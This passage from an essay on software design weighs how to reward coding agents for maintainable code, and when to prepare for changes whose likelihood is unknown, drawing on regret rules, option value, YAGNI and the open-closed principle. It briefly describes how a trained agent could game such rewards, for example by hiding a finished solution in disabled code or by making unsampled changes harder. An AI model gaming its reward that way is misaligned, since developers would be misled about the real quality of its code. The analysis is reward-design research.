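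### An episode with follow-on tasks

A training episode based on follow-on tasks could run like this:

1. The agent in training, the author, receives a task and writes a program.
2. Hidden tests check the program. If it fails, the reward is zero and the episode ends.
3. A task generator chooses ten changes that the author hasn't seen.
4. A separate maintainer agent, which the training leaves unchanged, attempts each one on a fresh copy of the program.
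5. Hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything that should have stayed the same.
6. The author's reward is the share of changes that pass, perhaps minus a charge for the maintainer's time.

Without step 2, the reward would mostly measure whether the author's program was correct. When agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues continued from their own code, two thirds of the inherited programs already failed earlier tests. When the inherited program passed them all and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (2.7 points better, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1). An agent can learn to preserve earlier behaviour from ordinary tests, which require far fewer resources. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for instance, uses a reward that drops to zero if any previously passing test fails.

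Step 2 may leave little for the reward to measure. If correct agent code is on average as easy to extend as the developers' code, correct attempts could also differ little from one another. CodeThread is evidence against this, since agent code there passed the old tests and still did worse, though its tasks were often larger, with changes across several files, and its models were older. Individual programs could also differ a lot even if the averages are equal. Nobody has measured how much correct attempts at the same task differ in how easy they are to extend, and it would be worth finding out before paying for the training.

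### Cost, delay and noise

Follow-on tasks multiply the computation needed for training, which is already large. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how a language model was trained, reports that each reward for a coding agent requires starting an isolated computer environment and running tests after tens or hundreds of actions. That training used about 4,000 tasks, left another 10,000 unused, and stopped when the available computing time ran out. A common training method makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With eight attempts and ten follow-on tasks for each, the episode above needs up to 88 agent runs instead of 8.

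Longer series take even more time to run. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark that could almost serve as a training environment. It has 69 tasks with 5 to 15 dependent steps, and hidden tests or speed measurements give each step a reward of 0 or 1. An average task has about eight steps with a limit of two to four hours each, so one attempt can take between 17 and 33 hours. The nine models tested left 38 of the tasks unsolved. If the reward depended on finishing the whole task, every attempt at these 38 would score zero and the agent would learn nothing.

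The delay makes it harder to identify which decisions led to the reward. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem even for single tasks, where success or failure appears only after a long series of actions. With follow-on tasks, an author may decide in its first minute to group code by shape and receive a single score only after ten other runs have finished. That score also depends on chance in the maintainer's runs. Suppose one program lets the maintainer succeed on 55% of changes and another on 50%. With ten changes each, the better program scores higher only about half the time, and the worse one scores higher in about a third of cases. Training can average out this noise, but only over many more episodes.

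### Learning the generator's preferences

Training averages out sampling error, which varies randomly from episode to episode, but it doesn't average out an error in the distribution of change requests, because that error biases the agent in the same direction every time.

Suppose the task generator produces four new operations for every new shape. Grouping code by operation then earns higher rewards than grouping it by shape, because the average change touches 1.6 places instead of 4.2, and the agent will learn to group by operation. If its users later ask for three new shapes for every new operation, its programs will have the wrong grouping for those requests.

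The bound offers less protection here than it did for two fixed programs, because training searches through many possible programs and can widen the range. If the generator never produces new shapes, a program that needs 50 edits for a new shape gets the same reward as one that needs 4. The reward does not discourage the agent from making unsampled changes harder in order to make sampled ones slightly easier. An agent trained on MaintainBench's four types of change might learn to put a conversion layer around every input, because a quarter of the tasks change the data structure. Later maintainers would have to read those layers even in programs whose data structure never changes.

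Filtering the training tasks distorts the mix further. *Rufus-Air* left out tasks that the model always or never solved, since the model can't learn from a task when every attempt gets the same score. The same filter on follow-on tasks would remove easy requests, which are a large part of ordinary maintenance, such as raising the price of a heavy parcel.

An agent trained with one maintainer model might also learn a style that suits only that model. In MaintainBench, MaintainCoder's lead over plain GPT-4o-mini almost disappeared when a different model made the changes. A developer would therefore do better to train the agent with several maintainer models.

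### Hidden, varied and independently written tasks

Hiding the follow-on tasks prevents the author from preparing for a specific one, for example by leaving a finished solution in a disabled part of the program. But although the author never sees the task distribution p, over thousands of episodes it learns from the rewards which designs do well on tasks drawn from p.

More varied tasks help by leaving fewer kinds of change unsampled. Varying the mix from episode to episode helps less than one might expect, because an author that can't tell which mix it faces should design for the average. Suppose shapes account for 90% of requests in half of the episodes and 10% in the other half. The average is 50%, which makes program B the better choice, at 2.5 edits per change against 3 for program A. An author that is told the mix before it starts can choose A in the first kind of episode and B in the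 second, for an average of 1.35 edits per change. Training with the mix disclosed would teach an agent to fit its design to a forecast, but somebody would have to supply the forecast when the agent is used.

If one language model writes the programs and a similar one invents the changes, both may overlook the same possibilities. People who maintain real projects would probably think of others if they wrote the tasks independently, but their time is expensive. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, and spent over 40 hours on each. At that rate, the 4,000 tasks used for *Rufus-Air* would take about 80 person-years. Generating tasks from existing code is far cheaper. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a system that automatically produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases, but it builds them from functions the code already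 has, so they are a poor guide to what users will ask for next. Maintainers' tasks also have their own distribution of changes, which reflects the projects they know and the tasks they find interesting.

Real use could replace the task generator. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses the share of an agent's lines that survive until developers merge the finished change into the project. That period is usually too short for later requests to arrive. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training the company's coding model on live use, after which the agent's edits persisted in users' codebases 2.28% more often. These users make their own change requests, so nobody has to guess the distribution. But an edit can persist because it was easy to build on, because nobody needed to change that part of the program, or because the code was so messy that developers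 were afraid to change it.

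## Choosing a design when the distribution stays unknown

Stakeholders' lists, old records and sampled tasks can narrow down the change distribution, but a team usually has to choose a design before any of them yields a reliable estimate. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities, and programmers have their own, such as building nothing until somebody needs it. If one of these rules worked well enough, the team would not need to know the distribution.

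### Equal odds, worst cost and worst regret

A third design for the drawing program, program C, keeps its 20 pieces of code in a lookup table with some supporting code. Adding either a shape or an operation means editing three places. The table below compares it with programs A and B. "Regret" is the number of extra places a team must edit compared with the program that needs the fewest edits for the change that arrives. A new operation takes 5 edits in A and 1 in B, so a team that chose A has a regret of 4.

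| | New shape | New operation | Average at equal odds | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Program B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Program C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A team that considers both changes equally likely chooses B, while a team that wants to minimize its worst-case cost or worst-case regret chooses C.

Yet C doesn't average the fewest places changed at any value of p, the share of requests that add a shape. A and B tie at p = 4/7, where both average about 2.71 places, and at any other p one of them averages less than that. A team that chooses C therefore knows that A or B would average fewer places, but not which one.

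A firm that writes many programs can protect itself with fewer edits than C requires. If it randomly assigns A to three sevenths of the programs and B to the rest, a change touches 2.71 places on average, whether users ask for shapes or for operations, compared with 3 for C. The same applies to a coding agent that writes thousands of programs. A team with only one program can choose at random with the same odds and also expect 2.71, but it still ends up with a design in which some changes touch four or five places.

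That can be a good reason to choose C. Suppose the harm from a change grows with the square of the number of places, perhaps because long jobs miss deadlines and introduce more bugs. The harm is then 1 or 25 in program A, 16 or 1 in B and 9 in C, and C has the lowest average when p is between 53% and 67%. Worst-case rules make sense for teams that can't cope with a change in many places, but such a team can include the extra harm in its measure of each change and still use probabilities.

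Assuming equal odds is also a guess about p, and it depends on how finely the team divides up the changes, as it did in ALMA. The other two rules don't need probabilities, but they need a list of changes, and one addition to the list can decide the result. If the team adds a request to translate the whole program into another programming language, which costs 20 in A, 21 in B and 25 in C, then A has the lowest worst cost and B has the lowest worst regret, however likely or unlikely the request is. Most teams would leave this request off the list because they think it's unlikely, so they would still be relying on a judgment about probability.

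Even a rough range for p can affect the decision more than the choice of rule. If the team is sure that p is between 40% and 65%, program B averages at most 2.95 places and has both the lowest worst-case average and the lowest worst-case regret.

### Flexibility as a longer menu

Programmers often say they want a flexible design because they don't know what changes will be requested. In economics, Kreps (1979) studied this preference in general terms in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. The paper considers people who choose a set of options now and one item from the set later, like someone who books a restaurant today without knowing whether they will want fish or steak. Such a person may prefer a restaurant that serves both to any that serves only one of them.

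Kreps's theorem has two main conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some dishes to a menu is worth nothing to the diner, adding them to a longer version of that menu must be worth nothing too. People who meet these conditions choose as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu like this:

value of menu = Σ (value of the best item on the menu under taste s)

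The sum runs over every taste s on the list. The list comes from the diner's choices between menus, so nobody has to ask the diner about future tastes.

A design also determines a menu, the set of changes its owners can manage. If a team can edit at most three places per change, program A's menu contains only new shapes, B's contains only new operations, and C's contains both. By the first condition, C is then at least as good as A or B, which may explain why designs like C appeal to people. But if the limit is two places, C's menu is empty, and if it is four, B's menu also contains both kinds of change. A team must therefore set the limit before using the comparison, which ignores differences in the number of places edited within that limit.

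The theorem also can't determine how likely a manager thinks each kind of request is. Suppose a manager would spend up to 30 extra hours on a design that makes new shapes easy to add, 20 on one that makes new operations easy to add, and 50 on one that does both. The manager may think the next big request has a 60% chance of being for a shape and a 40% chance of being for an operation, with 50 hours to save in either case. Or the manager may think the chances are 20% and 80%, with savings of 150 and 25 hours. Both sets of beliefs lead to the same choices, because the choices depend only on each probability multiplied by its saving.

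Later economists inferred more about people's future tastes by observing more choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that choices among a richer set of menus identify an essentially unique list of future tastes, but they did not identify the probabilities of those tastes. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009), Sadowski pointed out that existing models couldn't separate tastes from beliefs, and let people's choices of menu depend on the information they had. Ahn and Sarver combined the choice of menu with the later choice from it, which identifies the probabilities for people who anticipate their own choices correctly. They also described people who completely overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have.

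In software, the equivalent would be to compare what a team prepared for with what its users later requested. But all of these results infer people's beliefs from their choices, and those beliefs can be wrong. At Dutch Customs, an economist who knew exactly what the stakeholders believed in 1999 would probably have found that they assigned no probability to needing to let several people work on one declaration.

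Kreps's first condition also holds only if extra options add no work. In code they usually do, because somebody has to write them and later maintainers have to read them.

### Modules as options

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, two business scholars, applied the idea to modules. If a module hides its design from the rest of the system, developers can try a replacement and keep whichever version is better.

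Suppose a new version of a module is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the old one. The average change is zero, but a team that discards bad versions gains 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average. With two such modules, the option to replace them is worth 10 if the team can replace each separately. If it can only replace both together, it gains 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so the option is worth 5. This is the argument for splitting a system into modules even when nobody knows which new versions will succeed.

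Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, name three things that determine a module's value: its "technical potential", the cost of trying out a new version, and how many other parts of the system depend on it. Their model can be written as

net option value = σ × √n × Q(k) − k × c − Z

where σ is the technical potential, n the module's size in design decisions, k the number of new versions tried, c the cost of trying each one, and Z the cost of changing the modules that depend on it. Q(k) is the average gain from keeping the best of k random versions, or none if all are worse than the old one, and it is about 0.4 for a single try. The team picks the k that gives the highest value.

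With σ√n = 10, c = 2 and Z = 1, a single try is worth 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. If σ is half as large, it is worth −1, and the team should leave the module alone. σ, the module's technical potential, measures how much better a new version might turn out to be, which depends partly on what users will need. A module that hides how a program stores text in memory has a lot of technical potential if computers or texts are about to grow, and almost none if they are not.

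*The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) applied the model to Parnas's two versions of the indexing program. It represented each version as a design structure matrix, a square table with the design decisions along both sides and a mark wherever one decision depends on another. It also added "environment parameters" for facts outside the designers' control, such as the computer, the texts to be indexed and the kind of user. In these terms, an information-hiding design is good if a change to the environment affects the hidden modules but not the interfaces between them.

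The option values agreed with Parnas's preference for information hiding. This agreement is a useful check on the model but weak evidence that his preferred design is better, because the environment parameters cover much the same changes that Parnas had listed as likely. Adding a demand for speed, or for shifts generated in alphabetical order, might change the result.

Two of the same researchers, Cai and Sullivan, later described a tool that derives the matrix from a logical model of the design in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*. The tool can compute everything in the option formula except technical potential, which a person must supply. Cai and Sullivan also found that the original model had left out the indirect effects of replacing a module, where one change forces a second, which forces a third.

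Cai and Sullivan's work began with two engineers at a small company that earned its money by delivering a stream of enhancements to one large customer. The engineers thought the tool's design was slowing them down and wanted to restructure it. Management refused because restructuring would interrupt the deliveries and nobody could estimate the benefit. To settle such a case, Cai and Sullivan would model both designs, specify the change distribution as an expected sequence of changes or a random process that generates them, compare the cost of those changes in each design, and subtract the cost of switching.

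MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, report the more optimistic view that modular designs make future adaptations easier without anyone having to specify them in advance. This is partly true, because a designer using modules has to predict only the boundaries of a change, not its details. Whoever wrote Parnas's alphabetising module didn't need to know which faster sorting method somebody would later invent. But they did have to guess that sorting might change independently of shifting, and the request for sorted shifts would prove that guess wrong.

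### Waiting for the change to arrive

Option theory also gives reasons to postpone a decision. Sullivan's *The Business Value of Options in Software Products, Projects and Processes* gives the example of a restructuring that costs $1.6 million and pays off only if certain demands arrive. Suppose it would save $3 million if they arrive and $0.6 million if they don't, with even odds. Restructuring now is worth $0.2 million on average (1.8 − 1.6). If the team waits a year to see whether the demands arrive, it loses $0.2 million of the possible savings but pays for the work only if they do. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 million on average (half of 2.8 − 1.6). Restructuring now is better only if the chance of the demands arriving is above five in six. The team still has to estimate that chance, but knowing that it is below 80% is enough to justify waiting.

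Programmers know this advice as "you aren't gonna need it", or yagni. Kent Beck, who developed the Extreme Programming method, gave that answer every time his colleague Chet Hendrickson proposed building something the system would soon need.

In *Yagni*, Fowler (2015) explains the reasoning with a firm that insures ships. Its programmers are adding storm risks to their pricing software and expect to need piracy risks in six months. They could add piracy now, while they are already working on that code, but it would take two months. If a navy then wipes out the pirates, the firm has wasted those two months. If the pirates survive, the firm still starts selling storm insurance two months late, and the unused piracy code may add a couple of weeks to other work in the meantime. The programmers may also find after six months that they built the piracy code the wrong way and have to repair it.

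Building the feature early takes two months, counted here as eight weeks, and working around the unused code adds two more. Those ten weeks are spent whether or not the feature turns out to be needed. If the chance of needing it is one in three, building early saves time on average only if the same work would take more than 30 weeks later. At a 90% chance, the threshold is about 11 weeks. Neither threshold includes the lost sales.

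Fowler puts the chance that a planned feature is unnecessary at two thirds or more, citing research at Microsoft in which only a third of features improved the measures they were meant to. That research looked at whether features helped the business, not whether anyone would request them, and customers often ask for features that don't help. For a team deciding what to prepare for, the chance of a request could therefore be much higher than a third.

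The advice also covers abstractions added to make future changes easier, such as a general risk calculator built when the firm prices only storm risk. Fowler says it doesn't apply to tests or to tidying code, because waiting is only sensible if the code stays easy to change. He also accepts preparation that takes little work and adds hardly any complexity, such as keeping error messages in a table in case somebody later wants to translate them. He concedes that waiting sometimes makes a change much harder than it would have been earlier, but he thinks such cases are rare and that people remember them better than the cases where waiting saved work.

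Beck makes a stronger claim in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, an explanation he had a language model write for other models. He argues that building early is a mistake even if the guess is right, because the team gives up the option to build the right thing later and spends money before it has to. The objection that adding the structure later will be very expensive is, on this account, also a prediction. The argument is not about the effort of typing, so it still holds when an agent can type the code for almost nothing.

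The reply also applies to waiting, since "it will be easy to add later" is a prediction too. XP123's *Speculative Generality* describes programmers who wait as still placing a bet, only "the other way". The comparison with finance has the same weakness. Holding an option makes sense while the price of using it stays the same, but if that price will rise steeply next month, it can be better to use the option now.

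Some features do become much harder to add later. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs* ("probably are gonna need its"), endorses a list of exceptions that includes version numbers for interfaces, a record of when each item was created, and letting a user have several of something instead of one. A programmer can add a creation date in a minute on the first day, but three years later the dates of the existing records may be impossible to recover. A 1% chance of needing the dates is therefore probably enough to justify recording them from the start.

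Waiting also doesn't settle the choice between programs A and B, because the team has to group its five shapes and four operations somehow today. It can only choose the simpler grouping now and regroup the code if the requests turn out differently. If moving each of the 20 pieces counts as changing one place, regrouping B into A changes 20 places and saves three on each new shape, so it reduces the total work once the seventh shape is added. Whether waiting is practical depends mostly on how much work that regrouping takes.

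### Closing a design against chosen changes

Robert Martin, a writer on software design, took a different view in *The Open-Closed Principle* (1996), a column for The C++ Report. The principle, which Martin credits to Bertrand Meyer, is that programmers should be able to extend a module's behaviour without editing its existing code. Martin's example is also a drawing program. If each shape is a class with its own `Draw` method, the function that draws a list of shapes never has to change when someone adds a triangle, so Martin calls the function "closed" against new shapes.

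Then somebody asks for all circles to appear before all squares, and the function has to change. Martin tries to close the design against this too, by giving every shape a method that decides whether it comes before another shape. But those methods need editing whenever someone adds a shape, so the design is no longer closed against new shapes. Moving the order into a table of shape names solves that, but the table still can't handle an order that doesn't depend on shape type, such as drawing the furthest shapes first.

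Martin concludes that no significant program can be completely closed, so closure has to be "strategic". Designers choose which kinds of change to close the program against, using their experience of the users and the industry to judge which are most probable. In a 2013 post for 8th Light, a software company, Martin regretted the article's most extreme sentence, that nobody may edit a closed module's source code, but pointed out that the article also made this more moderate argument.

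Martin's design, which gives each shape its own class, is program A. None of the changes in his column adds a new operation, which is the kind of change A handles badly. His advice is right for teams that know their industry, but it depends on knowing which changes are likely, and here that is unknown.

A team can combine the two positions by writing the simplest program first, waiting for one request, and then protecting the code against more of the same kind. Suppose the team starts out treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the first request is for a shape, the chance that the next one is also for a shape rises to two thirds, which is above the break-even point of 4/7, so program A becomes the better choice. If the first request is for an operation, the chance of a shape falls to one third, and program B is better. The starting assumption is a guess, though, and a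 team that believed p was close to one half would need many more requests before changing its mind.

### The cost of rewriting as an upper limit

A team can always throw a program away and build a new one that meets the new requirement, so no change has to cost more than R, the cost of that rebuild. The cost of making the same change to two different programs therefore differs by at most R, and so does their average cost under any distribution of changes. If R falls, so does the most that a wrong forecast can cost.

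In the shapes example, imagine an agent that can rewrite the whole drawing program for the effort of editing two places. A new operation in program A now costs 2 instead of 5, and a new shape in B costs 2 instead of 4:

| | New shape | New operation |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 2 |
| Program B | 2 | 1 |
| Program C | 2 | 2 |

The ranking of A and B still depends on p, and the break-even point is now one half, but the wrong choice adds at most one place to edit per change. C's protection is now worthless because both A and B dominate it.

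The differences narrow in this way only if rewriting gets cheaper faster than editing does. If an agent makes both ten times cheaper, a bad design is still several times as expensive to change as a good one. The absolute difference in cost may then be too small to worry about, though a firm that makes thousands of changes would notice it.

Rebuilding a small program already costs very little. Orlanski and colleagues report that running GPT-5.5 on SlopCodeBench cost an average of about $1.50 per stage, or $8 for all the stages of a problem. Across the models they tested, the cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. An agent that had built the code-search tool on regular expressions could have started again for a few dollars when the tool had to start matching the structure of code. But R is the price of a *correct* program, and most of these programs failed some of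 the hidden tests.

For large systems, the limit is still too high to matter for most changes. The customs system Sagitta took at least 60 person-years to develop. Even if agents could rebuild it for a hundredth of that effort, R would be about seven person-months, which is more than most change requests take.

Stored data can keep R high even when the code is short. Schools that use the drawing program have years of saved drawings. A rebuilt program has to open all of them, including those saved by buggy old versions, or somebody has to convert the files, check the results and keep a way to revert. This work grows with the amount and age of the data, and an agent that writes code faster can't recover missing data.

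Other people's code also makes a rewrite harder. If customers have written their own tools that call the program's `area` function, the rewrite has to keep that function working exactly as before, or all of those customers have to change their tools. The team doing the rewrite may not count this work, because other people do it.

Behaviour that nobody wrote down is probably the hardest part of a rewrite. An agent can reproduce only the behaviour it knows about, and documents and tests cover only some of what the old program did. Users may rely on the rest, such as the order in which results appear or what happens when a field is empty. Some of the functions that agents rewrote for CodeThread passed their tests but differed from the originals in such ways, and a whole system has many more places for this to happen. The agent can look for undocumented behaviour in the old code, but this is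 quicker if the code is clear. R therefore depends partly on the quality of the old program, so clear names and good tests are still useful even when rewriting is easy.

Several of Willison's exceptions to waiting also come from stored data and outside users. A team that expects rewriting to become easy can therefore spend less time on how to group its code and more on file formats and public interfaces. If programs A and B saved the same files and offered the same functions to outsiders, an agent could regroup the code of one to match the other overnight without any user noticing. But if the file format allows only one owner per drawing, and a school later wants pupils to share their work, every saved drawing and every tool that reads them has to change.
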